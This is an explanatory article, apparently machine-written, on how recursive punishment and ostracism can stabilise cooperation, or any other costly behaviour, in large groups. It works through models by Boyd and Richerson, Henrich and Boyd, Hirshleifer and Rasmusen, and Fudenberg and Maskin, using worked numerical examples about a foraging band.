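# Punishing Those Who Do Not Punish: How Recursive Enforcement Can Stabilise Almost Any Behaviour in Large Groups

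## Why punishing free riders raises a second free-rider problem

In recursive punishment, members of a group punish those who break a rule, those who fail to punish the rule-breakers, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Evolutionary theorists and economists study it as a possible explanation of how large groups of unrelated people get their members to make personal sacrifices. In 1992 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson used a mathematical model to show that recursive punishment can sustain cooperation in large groups, along with almost any other behaviour, useful or harmful. Their model addresses a difficulty with ordinary punishment, which a small example illustrates.

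A band of 30 foragers might build a long fence to steer pronghorn, a fast antelope-like animal, into a corral. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, describe a real fence of this kind near Mono Lake in the western United States. It was 2.3 kilometres long, with a corral at its end, and was made with about five thousand juniper posts. When the hunt succeeds, everyone in the band eats, including anyone who rested while the others cut posts. One person's absence hardly changes the catch, so each person does best by resting while the others work, but if all 30 rest, the fence doesn't get built.

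### The public goods game

Theorists model this situation as a public goods game. Each of n players chooses whether to contribute. A contribution costs the contributor c and produces a benefit b, which all n players share equally whether they contributed or not, so the contributor gets back only b/n. The game is a dilemma when b/n < c < b, because each contribution then produces a net gain for the group but a net loss for the contributor.

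The target behaviour is what the group's rule demands, which here is work on the fence. A defector is someone who does not do it. The analysis needs seven quantities. The values on the right are invented for the band of 30 and use one person's share of the building work as the unit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | group size | 30 |
| b | benefit of one cooperative act, shared by all | 3 |
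| c | cost of the target behaviour | 1 |
| k | cost of punishing one person | 0.1 |
| p | loss from being punished by one person | 0.2 |
| e | error rate: the chance that someone who means to do their part fails to | 0.01 |
| w | chance that the interaction continues for another round | 0.9 |

If all 30 contribute, each earns b − c = 2 per round. A lone defector among 29 contributors earns 29 × 0.1 = 2.9. A person who switches from working to resting gains c − b/n = 0.9, however many others contribute. With w = 0.9, the band can expect to play 1/(1 − w) = 10 rounds.

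### Why withholding cooperation fails in large groups

One response to a defector is to stop contributing. Between two people this is tit-for-tat, and it works well because a partner who cheats loses the other's cooperation. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, analyse a version for larger groups, in which a player contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least a threshold number of members contributed in the previous round.

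If the threshold is all 30 members, a single lapse ends the work for good. When everyone else follows the rule without error, defecting leaves a member worse off, because a defector collects 2.9 once and nothing afterwards, while a member of a working band can expect 2 a round for ten rounds. But people sometimes fall ill or forget the day. At an error rate of one in a hundred, a pair can expect about fifty rounds before the first lapse, a group of 30 can expect about four, and a group of 300 would rarely get through the first round.

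Lowering the threshold to 20 protects the band against accidents, but it also protects free riders. A lone defector now collects 2.9 in every round, while the others keep working and earn 2 or slightly less. Several more members could defect before anyone stopped work.

Withholding work is a poor way to punish a defector because it also hurts the people who cooperate. When one member of the band stops working in protest at one defector, the defector loses 0.1 per round, but so does each of the 28 people still working, who together lose 2.8. The protester ends up 0.9 better off, so observers cannot easily tell whether someone who stops working is punishing a defector or free riding.

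Such a strategy must also be able to spread when it is rare. A lone reciprocator among defectors makes the first contribution and gets nothing back. The strategy can spread only if reciprocators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which happens to some degree when group members are related and so share inherited dispositions. In pairs, even slight relatedness helps a lot. If relatedness is 0.05, the formula that Boyd and colleagues derive gives a rare reciprocator a one in 20 chance of having another as a partner. The chance that all the other members of a group of ten are reciprocators is about one in seven million, and for a group of 30 it is about one in eleven trillion.

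Boyd and Richerson analysed an earlier model of this kind in 1988. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, and Boyd summarise its result in *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), writing that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation of this sort in groups larger than about ten unless relatedness is very high.

Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, called the conclusion premature because the 1988 strategies switch cooperation on or off at a threshold. When Takezawa had players adjust their contributions continuously to the average of what the others gave, the results changed significantly. A blog post, *The role of reciprocity* (2012), argues that most reciprocity runs between two people, and that overlapping pairs can hold a large group together. That is true of favours between friends, but it helps less with the fence, which benefits everybody at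 once. If a friend of the defector responds by withdrawing a private favour, only the defector loses, and the friend is in effect punishing the defector rather than reciprocating in the group task.

The 2014 model also softens the older result somewhat by replacing the 1988 assumption about how relatives cluster in groups, which Boyd and colleagues consider unrealistic. In the new model, tolerant strategies, such as contributing as long as three people in a group of ten do, can spread when rare. But they need relatedness at the high end of the measured range, and they end in a mixture where only a minority contributes. Strategies that insist on contributions from most of the group are still very unlikely to spread. So "about ten" is better read as a rough limit that depends on the details.

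People do cooperate in bigger groups than that. In 1771, a European traveller saw between 350 and 600 people working a caribou driveline near the Coppermine River in northern Canada, one of many cases that Boyd and Richerson collect. Their cases show that foragers without states cooperated in such large groups, but not how common this was, because they looked for cases where they expected to find them.

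### Punishment aimed at defectors

Unlike withholding cooperation, punishment can target the defector alone. The builders might shame or beat the idler, or take away the idler's share of the meat, and carry on building. Punishing defectors is called first-order punishment. Each time someone punishes a defector, it lowers the punisher's payoff by k and the defector's by p.

Let the band contain D defectors and M punishers, where punishers contribute and also punish every defector. The remaining members contribute but never punish. In one round, leaving mistakes aside for the moment, the payoffs are:

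- defector: b(n − D)/n − pM
- contributor who never punishes: b(n − D)/n − c
- punisher: b(n − D)/n − c − kD

With two defectors and 20 punishers, each person's share of the common benefit is 2.8. A defector ends up with −1.2, so punishment makes defecting much worse than contributing. The eight contributors who never punish earn 1.8 each, and the punishers earn 1.6 each.

The first term is the same in all three lines. Punishers and non-punishing contributors also both bear c, so their payoffs differ only by kD, the cost of each punishment times the number of people to punish. The non-punishing contributor is a second-order free rider, someone who performs the target behaviour and benefits from living in a band where idling is unprofitable, but leaves the cost of punishing to others. Price and colleagues (2002) describe the provision of punishment as itself a public good. They had reviewed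 experiments in which people pay to punish free riders whom they are unlikely to meet again. In their view, such findings leave the evolution of collective action as mysterious as before, because they show that people punish but not how a disposition to do so could survive.

How much does the second-order free rider save? It depends on how many defectors there are. With ten defectors in the band, a punisher falls behind by a full unit per round, as much as the building work itself costs. With two, the gap is 0.2. Once punishment has frightened off everyone who would defect on purpose, only accidents remain. Henrich and Boyd illustrate these with a friend who means to help with moving house but has car trouble on the way. The expected number of accidental defections is about ne, or 0.3 per round in the band, and the gap comes to roughly

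n × e × k = 30 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.03.

That disadvantage is small beside a payoff of about 2, and a 2003 simulation of competing groups by Boyd and others relied on it being small. But it stays above zero as long as people make mistakes, and at a fixed error rate it grows with the size of the group. With the same figures, it is 0.3 in a band of 300.

### Why a small disadvantage matters

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, it does better than any rare alternative. The idea applies wherever more successful behaviour becomes more common, whether because successful people have more children or because others copy them.

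A band made up entirely of punishers passes this test against defectors. A newcomer who rests instead of working meets 29 punishers and loses 5.8. Against second-order free riders it fails. A newcomer who works but never punishes does better than everyone else by about 0.03 per round, and so the type spreads, slowly at first. Nobody notices any harm, because the fence still goes up. The harm comes when punishers have become few. Defecting saves 0.9, and each punisher takes away 0.2, so five punishers are enough to deter it and four are not. When the fifth gives up, idling pays again. (If nobody ever made a mistake, punishers and second-order free riders would earn exactly the same. Punishing would then not do better than the alternative either, and the number of punishers could drift down by chance.)

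*When Punishment Pays*, a 2013 analysis of repeated games, argues that punishing is often in the punisher's own interest, because a punished defector may contribute in later rounds and the punisher shares in the proceeds. In the symbols above, if one person's punishment turns one defector into a contributor for all later rounds, the punisher's expected return is (b/n) × w/(1 − w). In the band of 30 that is 0.9, nine times the cost of 0.1. In a group of 300 with the same b and w, the return drops to 0.09, which is less than the cost.

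Even in the small band, a punisher gains only if their own punishing changes how defectors behave. Where five punishers suffice and 20 are at work, any one of them can quit without changing what a single defector does. This fits a finding from the 1992 paper that Henrich and Boyd report: when a punisher privately gains more than they lose by punishing, punishers may increase at first but cannot rise above a modest frequency. Boyd and Richerson accept that self-interest can explain enforcement in small groups. For large groups, they give the example of a battle with 300 fighters, one of whom hangs back. The chance of victory hardly changes, and whoever punishes the shirker bears the full burden of doing so. The group size at which the problem begins varies with the stakes, and Boyd and Richerson cite an estimate of three dozen people for warfare, with higher figures for less demanding tasks.

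Punishers may also gain a better reputation or an advantage over a rival, which is another proposed explanation for why they punish. But Boyd and Richerson point out that these gains have no causal connection with the public good. Someone who confronts a rival for personal advantage has just as much reason to do so when the rival has worked hard on the fence, unless the band already shares a norm that allows punishing idlers but not workers. The personal gains can help sustain such a norm once it exists, but they don't explain how it arose.

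### The problem moves up a step

The natural remedy is second-order punishment, which means punishing the people who fail to punish defectors. This solves the problem at that level. Suppose 20 members of the band are ready to punish anyone who lets a defector off. A person who skips one punishment saves 0.1 but loses 20 × 0.2 = 4, so punishing defectors is clearly worthwhile.

But the 20 who enforce this also pay k each time they do so. A member who works and punishes idlers, but doesn't punish leniency, avoids that cost and does better than they do. The advantage is smaller than before, because the occasion arises only when one member has failed to work and another has then failed to punish. Henrich and Boyd put it at about (ne)²k when mistakes are rare, which is 0.009 per round in the band. A third order of punishment, aimed at those who were lenient towards the lenient, would remove this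 advantage, but its own enforcers would pay a cost that others could avoid. The same problem would recur with each further order.

Henrich and Boyd reject two simple solutions to this problem. The first is to have a state or some other outside institution do the punishing. This describes modern life fairly well, but people cooperated in large groups before states existed, and many small societies today cooperate a great deal with little help from one. The second is to assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing. But hurting someone nearly always takes at least some time or carries some risk of injury, and any loss to the punisher, however small, brings the problem back.

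Ending the chain of punishment at some high step does not help either, at least while success alone decides which behaviour spreads. Nobody punishes people who fail to punish at the last step, so they do better than those who punish. Once enough people stop punishing there, the step below is no longer enforced, and the failure can spread down the chain. If every step needs another above it, it is unclear how the chain could end.

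## One rule that also covers those who do not punish

Boyd and Richerson's solution needs no final level of punishers. In their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, people follow a single rule that also applies to its enforcers: perform the target behaviour, and punish anyone who breaks this rule. A member of the band who lets an idler off has broken the rule, as has anyone who lets that lenient member off, and so on indefinitely. Boyd and Richerson call this the moralistic strategy, and people who follow it are moralists.

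The paper's two main results concern different kinds of punisher. People who punish only defectors can gain by doing so if the group isn't too large, but they always end up alongside others who don't punish. Moralists can make up nearly the whole population and stay that way if punishment hurts enough.

### The model

Groups of n people form at random from a large population, so fellow members are not close relatives. Each group then plays the public goods game repeatedly until it dissolves, with the costs, benefits and probabilities already defined. Each round has two stages. In the first, each member either performs the target behaviour or defects, sometimes by mistake. In the second, each member can punish any of the others.

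Each person has a strategy, a fixed plan for every situation that can come up. Strategies that earn more over the life of a group become more common in the population. Nobody in the model needs to calculate anything. Moralists punish because that is their strategy, and the strategy lasts only if the people who have it do well.

Four strategies matter for the two results.

| Strategy | Performs the target behaviour | Punishes |
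|---|---|---|
| Cooperator-punisher | always | defectors |
| Reluctant cooperator | only after someone has punished them | nobody |
| Easygoing cooperator | always | nobody |
| Moralist | always | defectors and everyone who failed to punish a violator |

The easygoing cooperator is the second-order free rider from the fence example. The reluctant cooperator, a new type, shirks until punished once and then cooperates.

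### When one person can afford to coerce the rest

Suppose that everyone in the population is a reluctant cooperator. Nobody works or punishes, so everyone earns zero. Now suppose one cooperator-punisher joins a band of 30. The figures are the ones used for the fence (b = 3, c = 1, k = 0.1, w = 0.9), except that a single punishment takes 1 from its target's payoff instead of 0.2. An idler who can expect one punishment every round does better by working, because idling saves only 0.9.

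In the first round the punisher works alone and punishes all 29 others. Working takes 1 from its payoff and returns 0.1, and punishing takes another 2.9, for a net loss of 3.8. From the second round on, everyone works and earns 2. The band can expect nine more rounds, so, ignoring mistakes, the punisher finishes about 14 ahead. Reluctant cooperators in bands without a punisher still earn nothing. Punishers therefore become more common, even though each gives up a good deal to punish others.

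The other 29 members of the punisher's band do better still. Each is punished once in the first round and then gains 2 a round like the punisher, for a total of about 17. This limits how common punishers can become. As their numbers rise, more bands already contain one, and a second punisher in the same band loses 2.8 by coercing people who were about to give in anyway. A reluctant cooperator in that second punisher's place would finish 2.7 higher. If punishers still became very common, easygoing cooperators would do slightly better than punishers because they would avoid the losses from punishing accidental defectors. Once punishers are rare again, many bands have nobody to coerce the idlers, and a lone punisher does well.

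Boyd and Richerson found that the population settles into a mixture of cooperator-punishers and reluctant cooperators, sometimes with easygoing cooperators as well. For this to happen, an individual must gain more from the group's cooperation than a single individual loses by coercing the other n − 1 members. In the example, the gain from nine rounds of full cooperation hardly changes as the band grows, but a lone punisher's first-round loss rises by 0.1 with every extra member and exceeds that gain beyond about 170 members.

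*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes between punishment that reduces the relative success of free riders and punishment that gets them to contribute. The lone punisher depends on getting them to contribute, and recovers the loss from punishing only because the reluctant cooperators start producing something of value. The first result therefore applies only to behaviour that benefits the punisher. It also does not support the idea that a large group will contain many punishers, since most people in the mixture leave the punishing to someone else.

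### How the regress closes

In a group of moralists, anyone who leaves the punishing to others becomes a target. The difficulty in the previous section was that each order of punishment seemed to need another above it. Henrich and Boyd's model treats these orders as separate traits. One trait decides whether a person cooperates, a second whether that person punishes defectors, a third whether that person punishes those who did not punish defectors, and so on. Someone can have the third trait without the second, and so punish others for not punishing defectors while also failing to punish them. An endless chain would need infinitely many such traits, and each would have to survive on its own.

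The moralistic strategy replaces the list with one piece of information about each member, their standing, which is either good or bad. Everyone begins in good standing. Members lose it if they break the rule, either by failing to perform the target behaviour or by failing to punish someone in bad standing, whatever the reason for that person's bad standing. They regain good standing once the others have punished them, and keep it as long as they follow the rule.

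Each judgement under this definition refers back to an earlier one, so the definition isn't circular, even though it mentions violators in explaining what a violator is. Whether Ben is in bad standing today depends on whether he failed to punish someone who was in bad standing yesterday. That person's standing depends on what happened before, and so on back to the first round, when everyone's record was clean. A short run in a band of moralists, where Ada, Ben and Cal each make one mistake, shows how standing is tracked.

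| Round | First stage | Second stage | In bad standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada fails to work | Everyone except Ben punishes Ada | Ben |
| 2 | Everyone works | Everyone except Cal punishes Ben | Cal |
| 3 | Everyone works | Everyone punishes Cal | Nobody |

In the earlier section's terms, round 1 contains first-order punishment, round 2 second-order and round 3 third-order. In round 3 the members only need to know that Cal is in bad standing, not that Cal spared Ben, who had spared Ada, who hadn't worked.

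Repetition also helps sustain punishment. Henrich and Boyd's game stops after a fixed number of punishment stages, but in Boyd and Richerson's model no one knows which round will be the last, so a failure to punish in any round can have consequences in the next.

It also matters that people can regain good standing. If one lapse left a person in bad standing permanently, then at an error rate of two in a hundred, about 18 per cent of the band would have failed to work at least once after ten rounds, and the rest would have to punish them in every later round. Those being punished would have no reason to work, because the others would punish them either way. If punishment restores good standing, a person who has slipped has the same reason as everyone else to cooperate in the next round.

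A related device appears in research on indirect reciprocity, where people help others because of their reputation instead of past favours. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated selection and mutation among competing groups and found that one simple norm emerged. Under this norm, a person gets a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing to help someone bad, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. As with standing, the judgement of an act depends on the recipient's record, and one good-or-bad label is enough. In their model, people who enforce the norm by refusing help are better off than if they had helped, whereas moralists lose k each time they punish and benefit from doing so only because they would otherwise risk being punished themselves.

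Henrich and Boyd accept that the infinite recursion is logically sound, but write that it "seems like a mathematical trick". They doubt that people punish those who failed to punish a non-punisher, and so on without end. Standing answers part of this objection, because people who use it don't have to think through a chain of any length. A judgement such as "she is no longer one of us" would do. But everyone in the band still has to know who is in bad standing, which means knowing who punished whom. An absence from the fence is easy to see, but it is much harder to establish whether Ben shunned Ada as he was supposed to, and both have some reason to hide it if he didn't.

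### Why the moralistic strategy is stable

Boyd and Richerson's second result is that moralists can resist rare newcomers of other types if being punished lowers a person's payoff enough. The derivation below is simpler than the one in the 1992 paper. It borrows Henrich and Boyd's assumption that people who intend to punish also fail to do so with probability e. It leaves out the share b/n that contributors get back from their own contribution, which makes the test harder to pass because that share would make refusing slightly less attractive.

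Take a group in which n − 1 members are moralists, and look at the remaining one. If this person refuses to perform the target behaviour, they save c. Each of the n − 1 others then tries to punish them and succeeds with probability 1 − e, so the refuser can expect to lose (n − 1)p(1 − e). Refusal does not pay if

c < (n − 1)p(1 − e).

Someone who means to work will sometimes fail by mistake, and the others will punish that person too. This doesn't affect the comparison, because with probability e the worker and the refuser end up in the same position, and otherwise the inequality determines which of them does better.

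Now suppose that the remaining member works but never punishes. On average (n − 1)e of the others defect by mistake in a round, so this person saves k(n − 1)e. The price comes later, and only if there was somebody to punish. The probability that all n − 1 others did their part is (1 − e)^(n−1), so the probability that at least one of them did not is 1 − (1 − e)^(n−1). In that case the lenient member is in bad standing, and if the group meets again, which happens with probability w, the others punish. Failing to punish does not pay if

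k(n − 1)e < w[1 − (1 − e)^(n−1)](n − 1)p(1 − e).

For example, a band of 30 might face a more demanding task than the fence, with c = 5, p = 1, k = 0.5, e = 0.02 and w = 0.9.

| Departure from the rule | Saving per round | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the target behaviour | 5 | 29 × 1 × 0.98 = 28.4 |
| Never punishing | 0.5 × 29 × 0.02 = 0.29 | 0.9 × 0.443 × 28.4 = 11.3 |

Both departures lose far more than they save. A reluctant cooperator who joins this group makes both mistakes, saving 5 and losing 28 in the first round. In later rounds, this person works like everyone else but still loses 11 a round for never punishing. An easygoing cooperator avoids the first loss but not the second. Easygoing cooperators undermined ordinary punishers by saving 0.03 a round, but among moralists that saving is far smaller than the loss of 11.

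The calculation looks the same at every order of punishment. Suppose a moralist has to decide whether to punish Cal, who spared Ben, who spared Ada. Sparing Cal saves the moralist 0.5, but if the group meets again, 29 people will punish the moralist, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 28.4 = 25.6. The figures for sparing Ada are the same. In the earlier chain, the advantage of shirking shrank with each order but never disappeared, even at the highest. Here too, occasions to punish someone like Cal are rarer than occasions to punish someone like Ada, but whenever one arises, the expected loss from shirking is about fifty times what it saves.

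Rare mistakes therefore do not harm the rule. When e is small, the chance that somebody slips is close to (n − 1)e, which is also the average number of slips, so the second condition reduces to roughly k < w(n − 1)p. As mistakes become rarer, the saving from not punishing and the loss from being punished for it shrink together. The rule also depends on occasional mistakes, because they expose the people who don't punish. Without any, easygoing cooperators could drift in among moralists just as they could among ordinary punishers.

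With the figures above, the first condition holds as long as p is greater than about 0.18, so each person's punishment can be mild if 29 people join in. Six punishers are enough to make refusal unprofitable, since together they take away 5.9 on average. One is enough to make leniency unprofitable, because a lenient member saves 0.29 a round but loses an average of 0.39 to that person's punishments. Enforcement is much easier to compel than the target behaviour because it reduces a member's payoff by much less, and a lower k would make it easier still. *Tit for Tattling* (2022), a study of how communication and cooperation could support each other, suggests that the literature's focus on costly punishment may come from Western ideas of what punishment looks like.

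### What the conditions leave out

The benefit b appears in neither condition. In the band of 30, each moralist loses about 5 a round to the target behaviour, 0.3 to punishing others and 0.6 to being punished for their own mistakes. Everyone comes out well ahead if b is 15 and loses nearly 6 a round if b is zero, but in both cases each member does better to comply than to refuse. The benefit determines whether the rule makes the group better off, whereas a person deciding whether to comply compares c with the punishment. Boyd and Richerson conclude that moralists can stabilise any individually costly behaviour, whether or not it helps the group, which is the "anything else" in the paper's title. Harmful customs are an obvious application.

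That conclusion relies on the strong assumption that moralists enforce whatever the rule happens to be. Theorists of cultural group selection, the idea that groups with more successful customs displace or absorb others, also start from the claim that social learning together with rewards and punishment can stabilise any group behaviour. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) reviews that work and questions whether people have a psychology that makes them punish norm-violators indiscriminately. In Smith's reading of the evidence, individuals and groups seem to evaluate their norms and reshape them in their own interest. This doesn't affect the algebra. People who dislike a rule may still find that obeying it is their best choice while everyone else enforces it. But they could also try to get the others to change the rule, which no strategy in the model can do.

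Under reciprocity, each extra member made cooperation more fragile, but here each one is another potential punisher, so the threat grows in proportion to group size. In a group of 300 whose members slip a tenth as often (e = 0.002), the average number of slips per round stays at about 0.6. A member who refuses still saves 5 but now loses about 298. One who never punishes still saves 0.3 and loses about 121.

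Those large numbers depend on two assumptions. One is that all 299 others see the violation and respond, each adding p to the violator's loss. In a town, perhaps a dozen people would know or care, and once the number of punishers per violation stops growing with group size, the threat stops growing too.

The other is that mistakes become rarer as the group grows. Every violation obliges all the other members to punish, and each may accidentally fail to. In the band of 30 with e = 0.02, one violation leads to about 0.6 accidental failures to punish, those lead to fewer still, and the sequence dies out. In a group of more than about 50 with the same error rate, each violation would produce more than one new violation on average, and the group would never finish punishing. Henrich and Boyd need a similar restriction in their model, where e has to be smaller than one divided by the group size.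 This is demanding for large groups, since members of a group of a thousand would have to fail less than once in every thousand times they were obliged to punish.

### Why a lone moralist loses

Both conditions describe a person surrounded by moralists. They show that the rule can last once nearly everyone follows it, however it became common. With the same figures as before, a single moralist among 29 people who neither work nor punish loses 5 by performing the target behaviour and 14.5 by punishing everyone else, a total of 19.5 in every round, less the small share of b that comes back. The others lose 1 each from being punished. Since they avoid losing 5 by refusing, none of them has a reason to change, and the moralist can keep punishing them until the band breaks up without converting anyone.

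The lone cooperator-punisher of the first result did well because one punishment was enough to make a reluctant cooperator work. A lone moralist can't get started in the same way, or live comfortably even among easygoing cooperators, who do their share without being told, because the moralist also demands that they punish. In a band of one moralist and 29 easygoing cooperators, there is a 44 per cent chance in each round that somebody slips. The moralist punishes that person. The other 28 don't, which puts them in bad standing, so the moralist has to punish all of them in the next round. They don't punish each other in that round either, so they are still in bad standing in the round after.

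From the first mistake onwards, a moralist therefore loses about 14 a round punishing a whole group of people who are willing to cooperate. A cooperator-punisher in the same position would lose 0.29. Requiring others to punish protects moralists from second-order free riders when moralists are common, but it also causes these large losses when they are rare.

Part of this problem affects every kind of punisher. *Tit for Tattling* points out that punishing, unlike cooperating, becomes less of a burden as it becomes more common. The burden is therefore greatest for whoever starts. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, raise the same objection to models in which people punish unconditionally and without coordinating. In those models, the first punishers suffer substantial losses and selection eliminates them.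 A group in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes can therefore be as stable as a group of moralists. Henrich and Boyd also find both outcomes in their model, and say that its stability conditions give no reason to expect one over the other.

In the 1992 paper, cooperator-punishers can spread from small numbers if the group is small enough and the behaviour useful enough, but they cannot take over. Moralists can hold a group of almost any size to almost any behaviour, but only once there are enough of them. In the band of 30, suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that everyone who isn't a moralist refuses to work or punish. If m of the other 29 members are moralists, a person who refuses loses m to punishment, while a person who joins the moralists loses 5 by working and 0.5 by punishing each remaining refuser. These losses are equal when m is 13, so a person does better as a moralist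 if at least 14 of the others are moralists, and better as a refuser if 12 or fewer are.

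## Why rational players would carry out the punishments

Boyd and Richerson's moralists punish without thinking ahead. Economists who study the same kind of rule assume that players think ahead, care only about their own payoffs and can change their minds at any moment. Among such players, a threat of punishment deters others only if the person making it would still want to carry it out after the offence.

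### Credible threats

Suppose the band of 30 builds the fence only once, and everyone plans to punish anyone who rests. If all 30 believe this, they all work. No member gains by changing plans alone, because resting would bring 29 punishments, and dropping the plan to punish would save nothing while nobody rests. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. But if somebody rests anyway, the work is already over, and each punisher would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. Rational players would therefore not punish, and a member who foresees this can safely rest.

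A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats of this sort. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, even after someone has broken the rule. The moralists' punishment of Cal, who had failed to punish another offender, meets this standard because a selfish member would lose far more by sparing him than they would save.

That calculation holds only if there is a good chance of another round. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can suffer later for what they do in it, so everyone rests. That leaves no future cooperation to lose in the round before, so everyone rests in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

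### A game of expulsion

Three years before Boyd and Richerson's paper, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) described a recursive rule that works even when everyone knows which round is the last. Each round of the game has two phases. In the ostracism phase, members can vote to expel any of the others, and a single vote is enough. In the dilemma phase, the remaining members choose whether to work. An expelled player misses that round's dilemma phase and the next vote, and can then rejoin unless someone votes against them again.

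The model has five main assumptions:

- In any one round, resting pays more than working, whatever the others do.
- An extra worker raises everyone's share, so a larger working group does better per head.
- If nobody works, the size of the group makes no difference to anyone's payoff.
- Members would rather be in the group than outside it, even if nobody works.
- Voting has no direct cost or benefit for the voter.

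Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also assume that working is worthwhile if everyone does it, and that a player loses more from a round outside the group (Y) than from a round of work (c). The following invented figures for the band of 30 fit these assumptions, with c = 1 and Y = 2.

| Situation | Payoff in that round |
|---|---|
| All 30 work | 2 each |
| One of the 30 rests | 2.8 for that member, 1.8 for each of the others |
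| The group expels one member and the other 29 work | −2 for the expelled member, 1.9 for each of the others |
| Nobody works | 0 each |

Voting doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, but expelling an offender who would have gone back to work lowers everyone else's from 2 to 1.9. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open their paper with a parable about a tribesman called Uurguu, who skips the hunt and makes a similar argument against being expelled. He says that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow, and that there will be more meat for all if he stays. The others expel him at once.

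Players following a strategy called Banishment work in every round except the last, and vote against anyone who broke the rule in the dilemma or ostracism phase just before. Members break the rule by resting, by voting against an innocent member, or by failing to vote against an offender. Someone who fails to vote against a lenient member is therefore also an offender, as is anyone who then fails to vote against that person. Expulsion lasts one round and clears the player's record, much as punishment restores good standing among moralists.

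### Working back from the last round

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen prove that Banishment is a subgame perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the end of the game. Here is the argument for a game of ten rounds with the figures above.

1. **Dilemma phase of round 10.** Nothing comes afterwards, so everyone rests and earns 0.
2. **Ostracism phase of round 10.** Everyone knows that nobody is going to work, so losing a member costs the others nothing. Voting is free as well. Members are therefore willing to expel anyone who broke the rule in round 9.
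3. **Dilemma phase of round 9.** A member who rests gets 2.8 instead of 2, but the others then expel that member, who gets −2 instead of 0 in round 10. Resting gains 0.8 and loses 2.
4. **Ostracism phase of round 9.** Suppose that someone rested in round 8 and one member considers sparing them. The other votes will expel the offender anyway, so sparing them saves nothing. The lenient member will now face expulsion in round 10 and may as well rest in round 9, which again gains 0.8 and loses 2.
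5. **Earlier rounds.** The same comparisons apply, except that expulsion now also costs the offender a round of cooperation. Resting in round 5 gains 0.8 in that round and loses 4 in the next, when the offender gets −2 instead of 2.

The full proof also covers some odd cases, such as a member voting out everybody else so that nobody remains to retaliate. That member would then have nobody to cooperate with for the round.

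Players must also care enough about the next round. They do if δY is greater than c, where δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The number of rounds doesn't matter, and the result also holds if expulsion requires a majority vote or is permanent.

Before the last round, members expel offenders even though this leaves the group worse off, because a lenient member would get only a share of the benefit of keeping the offender but would bear the whole penalty for leniency.

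The recursion also allows a mild penalty to work. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention a simpler strategy in which members wait until the final ostracism phase and then expel everyone who has ever defected. Nobody needs to punish leniency, because members lose nothing by expelling someone at that point. But someone who rests in all nine earlier rounds gains 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, so the single expulsion at the end would have to impose a larger loss than that. Under Banishment, a loss of 2 is enough because it can follow each offence immediately.

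### What a small cost does to the chain

The whole argument depends on step 2, where members are indifferent between expelling an offender and letting the offender stay. If voting directly lowers a member's payoff at all, that member prefers not to expel.

Suppose each vote lowers the voter's payoff by 0.01. Nobody votes in round 10, because voting then brings no gain. Nobody is therefore punished for resting in round 9, so everyone rests. In the ostracism phase of round 9, members know that nobody will work in that round and that nobody will punish leniency in the next, so they don't vote then either. The same happens in every earlier round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give prison, which taxpayers have to fund, as an example of costly punishment.

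A small direct gain from punishing is just as damaging. If members could seize an expelled person's property, they would expel people in the last round whether or not those people had broken the rule. Workers would face the same treatment as idlers, so they would have no reason to work.

This is the same difficulty that arose earlier with the highest order of punishment, but here it arises at the end of the game. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen address it by adding "a little morality", a small pleasure in expelling someone who has broken the Banishment rule. If that pleasure adds 0.02 to a member's payoff and voting subtracts 0.01, members strictly prefer to expel offenders in round 10, and the rest of the proof holds.

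The pleasure also makes cooperation under Banishment the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Without it, another equilibrium is for everyone to rest in every round and never expel anybody. The pleasure rules this out because a member can gain by voting out someone who rested.

Carrying out punishments takes much less morality than working on principle would. A member who works without any threat of punishment gives up 0.8 in every round, whereas the pleasure of punishing only has to exceed what a member loses by voting. Altruism would not be a substitute, since altruists might be unwilling to expel anyone.

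The uniqueness result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people enjoy punishing breaches of Banishment in particular, which already settles which rule they want to enforce. If they enjoyed punishing breaches of some other rule, they might enforce that one instead. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen themselves show that ostracism can sustain a harmful custom. Henrich and Boyd repair the last step without assuming any taste for punishment, relying instead on a slight tendency to copy the majority.

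The model also doesn't cover many real groups. Firms that fix prices usually can't expel a competitor who undercuts them, and they would be glad if that competitor left.

### When no round is known to be the last

If there is always a chance that the game will continue, rational players can punish even when doing so directly lowers their own payoff, as it does for moralists, because the others can punish them later if they don't. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) worked out how far this reasoning extends.

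The folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published it, concerns the payoffs that players can average over an endlessly repeated game. Each player has a reservation value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the fence game with p = 0.2, it is −5.8 a round, because 29 people can punish the same member in every round whatever that member does. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than their reservation value is the outcome of some equilibrium.

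The proof for Nash equilibrium is short. Everyone follows an agreed plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the reservation value forever. But punishing forever may hurt the punishers more than stopping would, so the threat may not be credible. Earlier theorists had solved this for players who don't discount the future. In their solution, the others punish an offender for long enough to cancel the gain. Anyone who fails to take part is also punished, for long enough to make refusing unprofitable, and so on without end.

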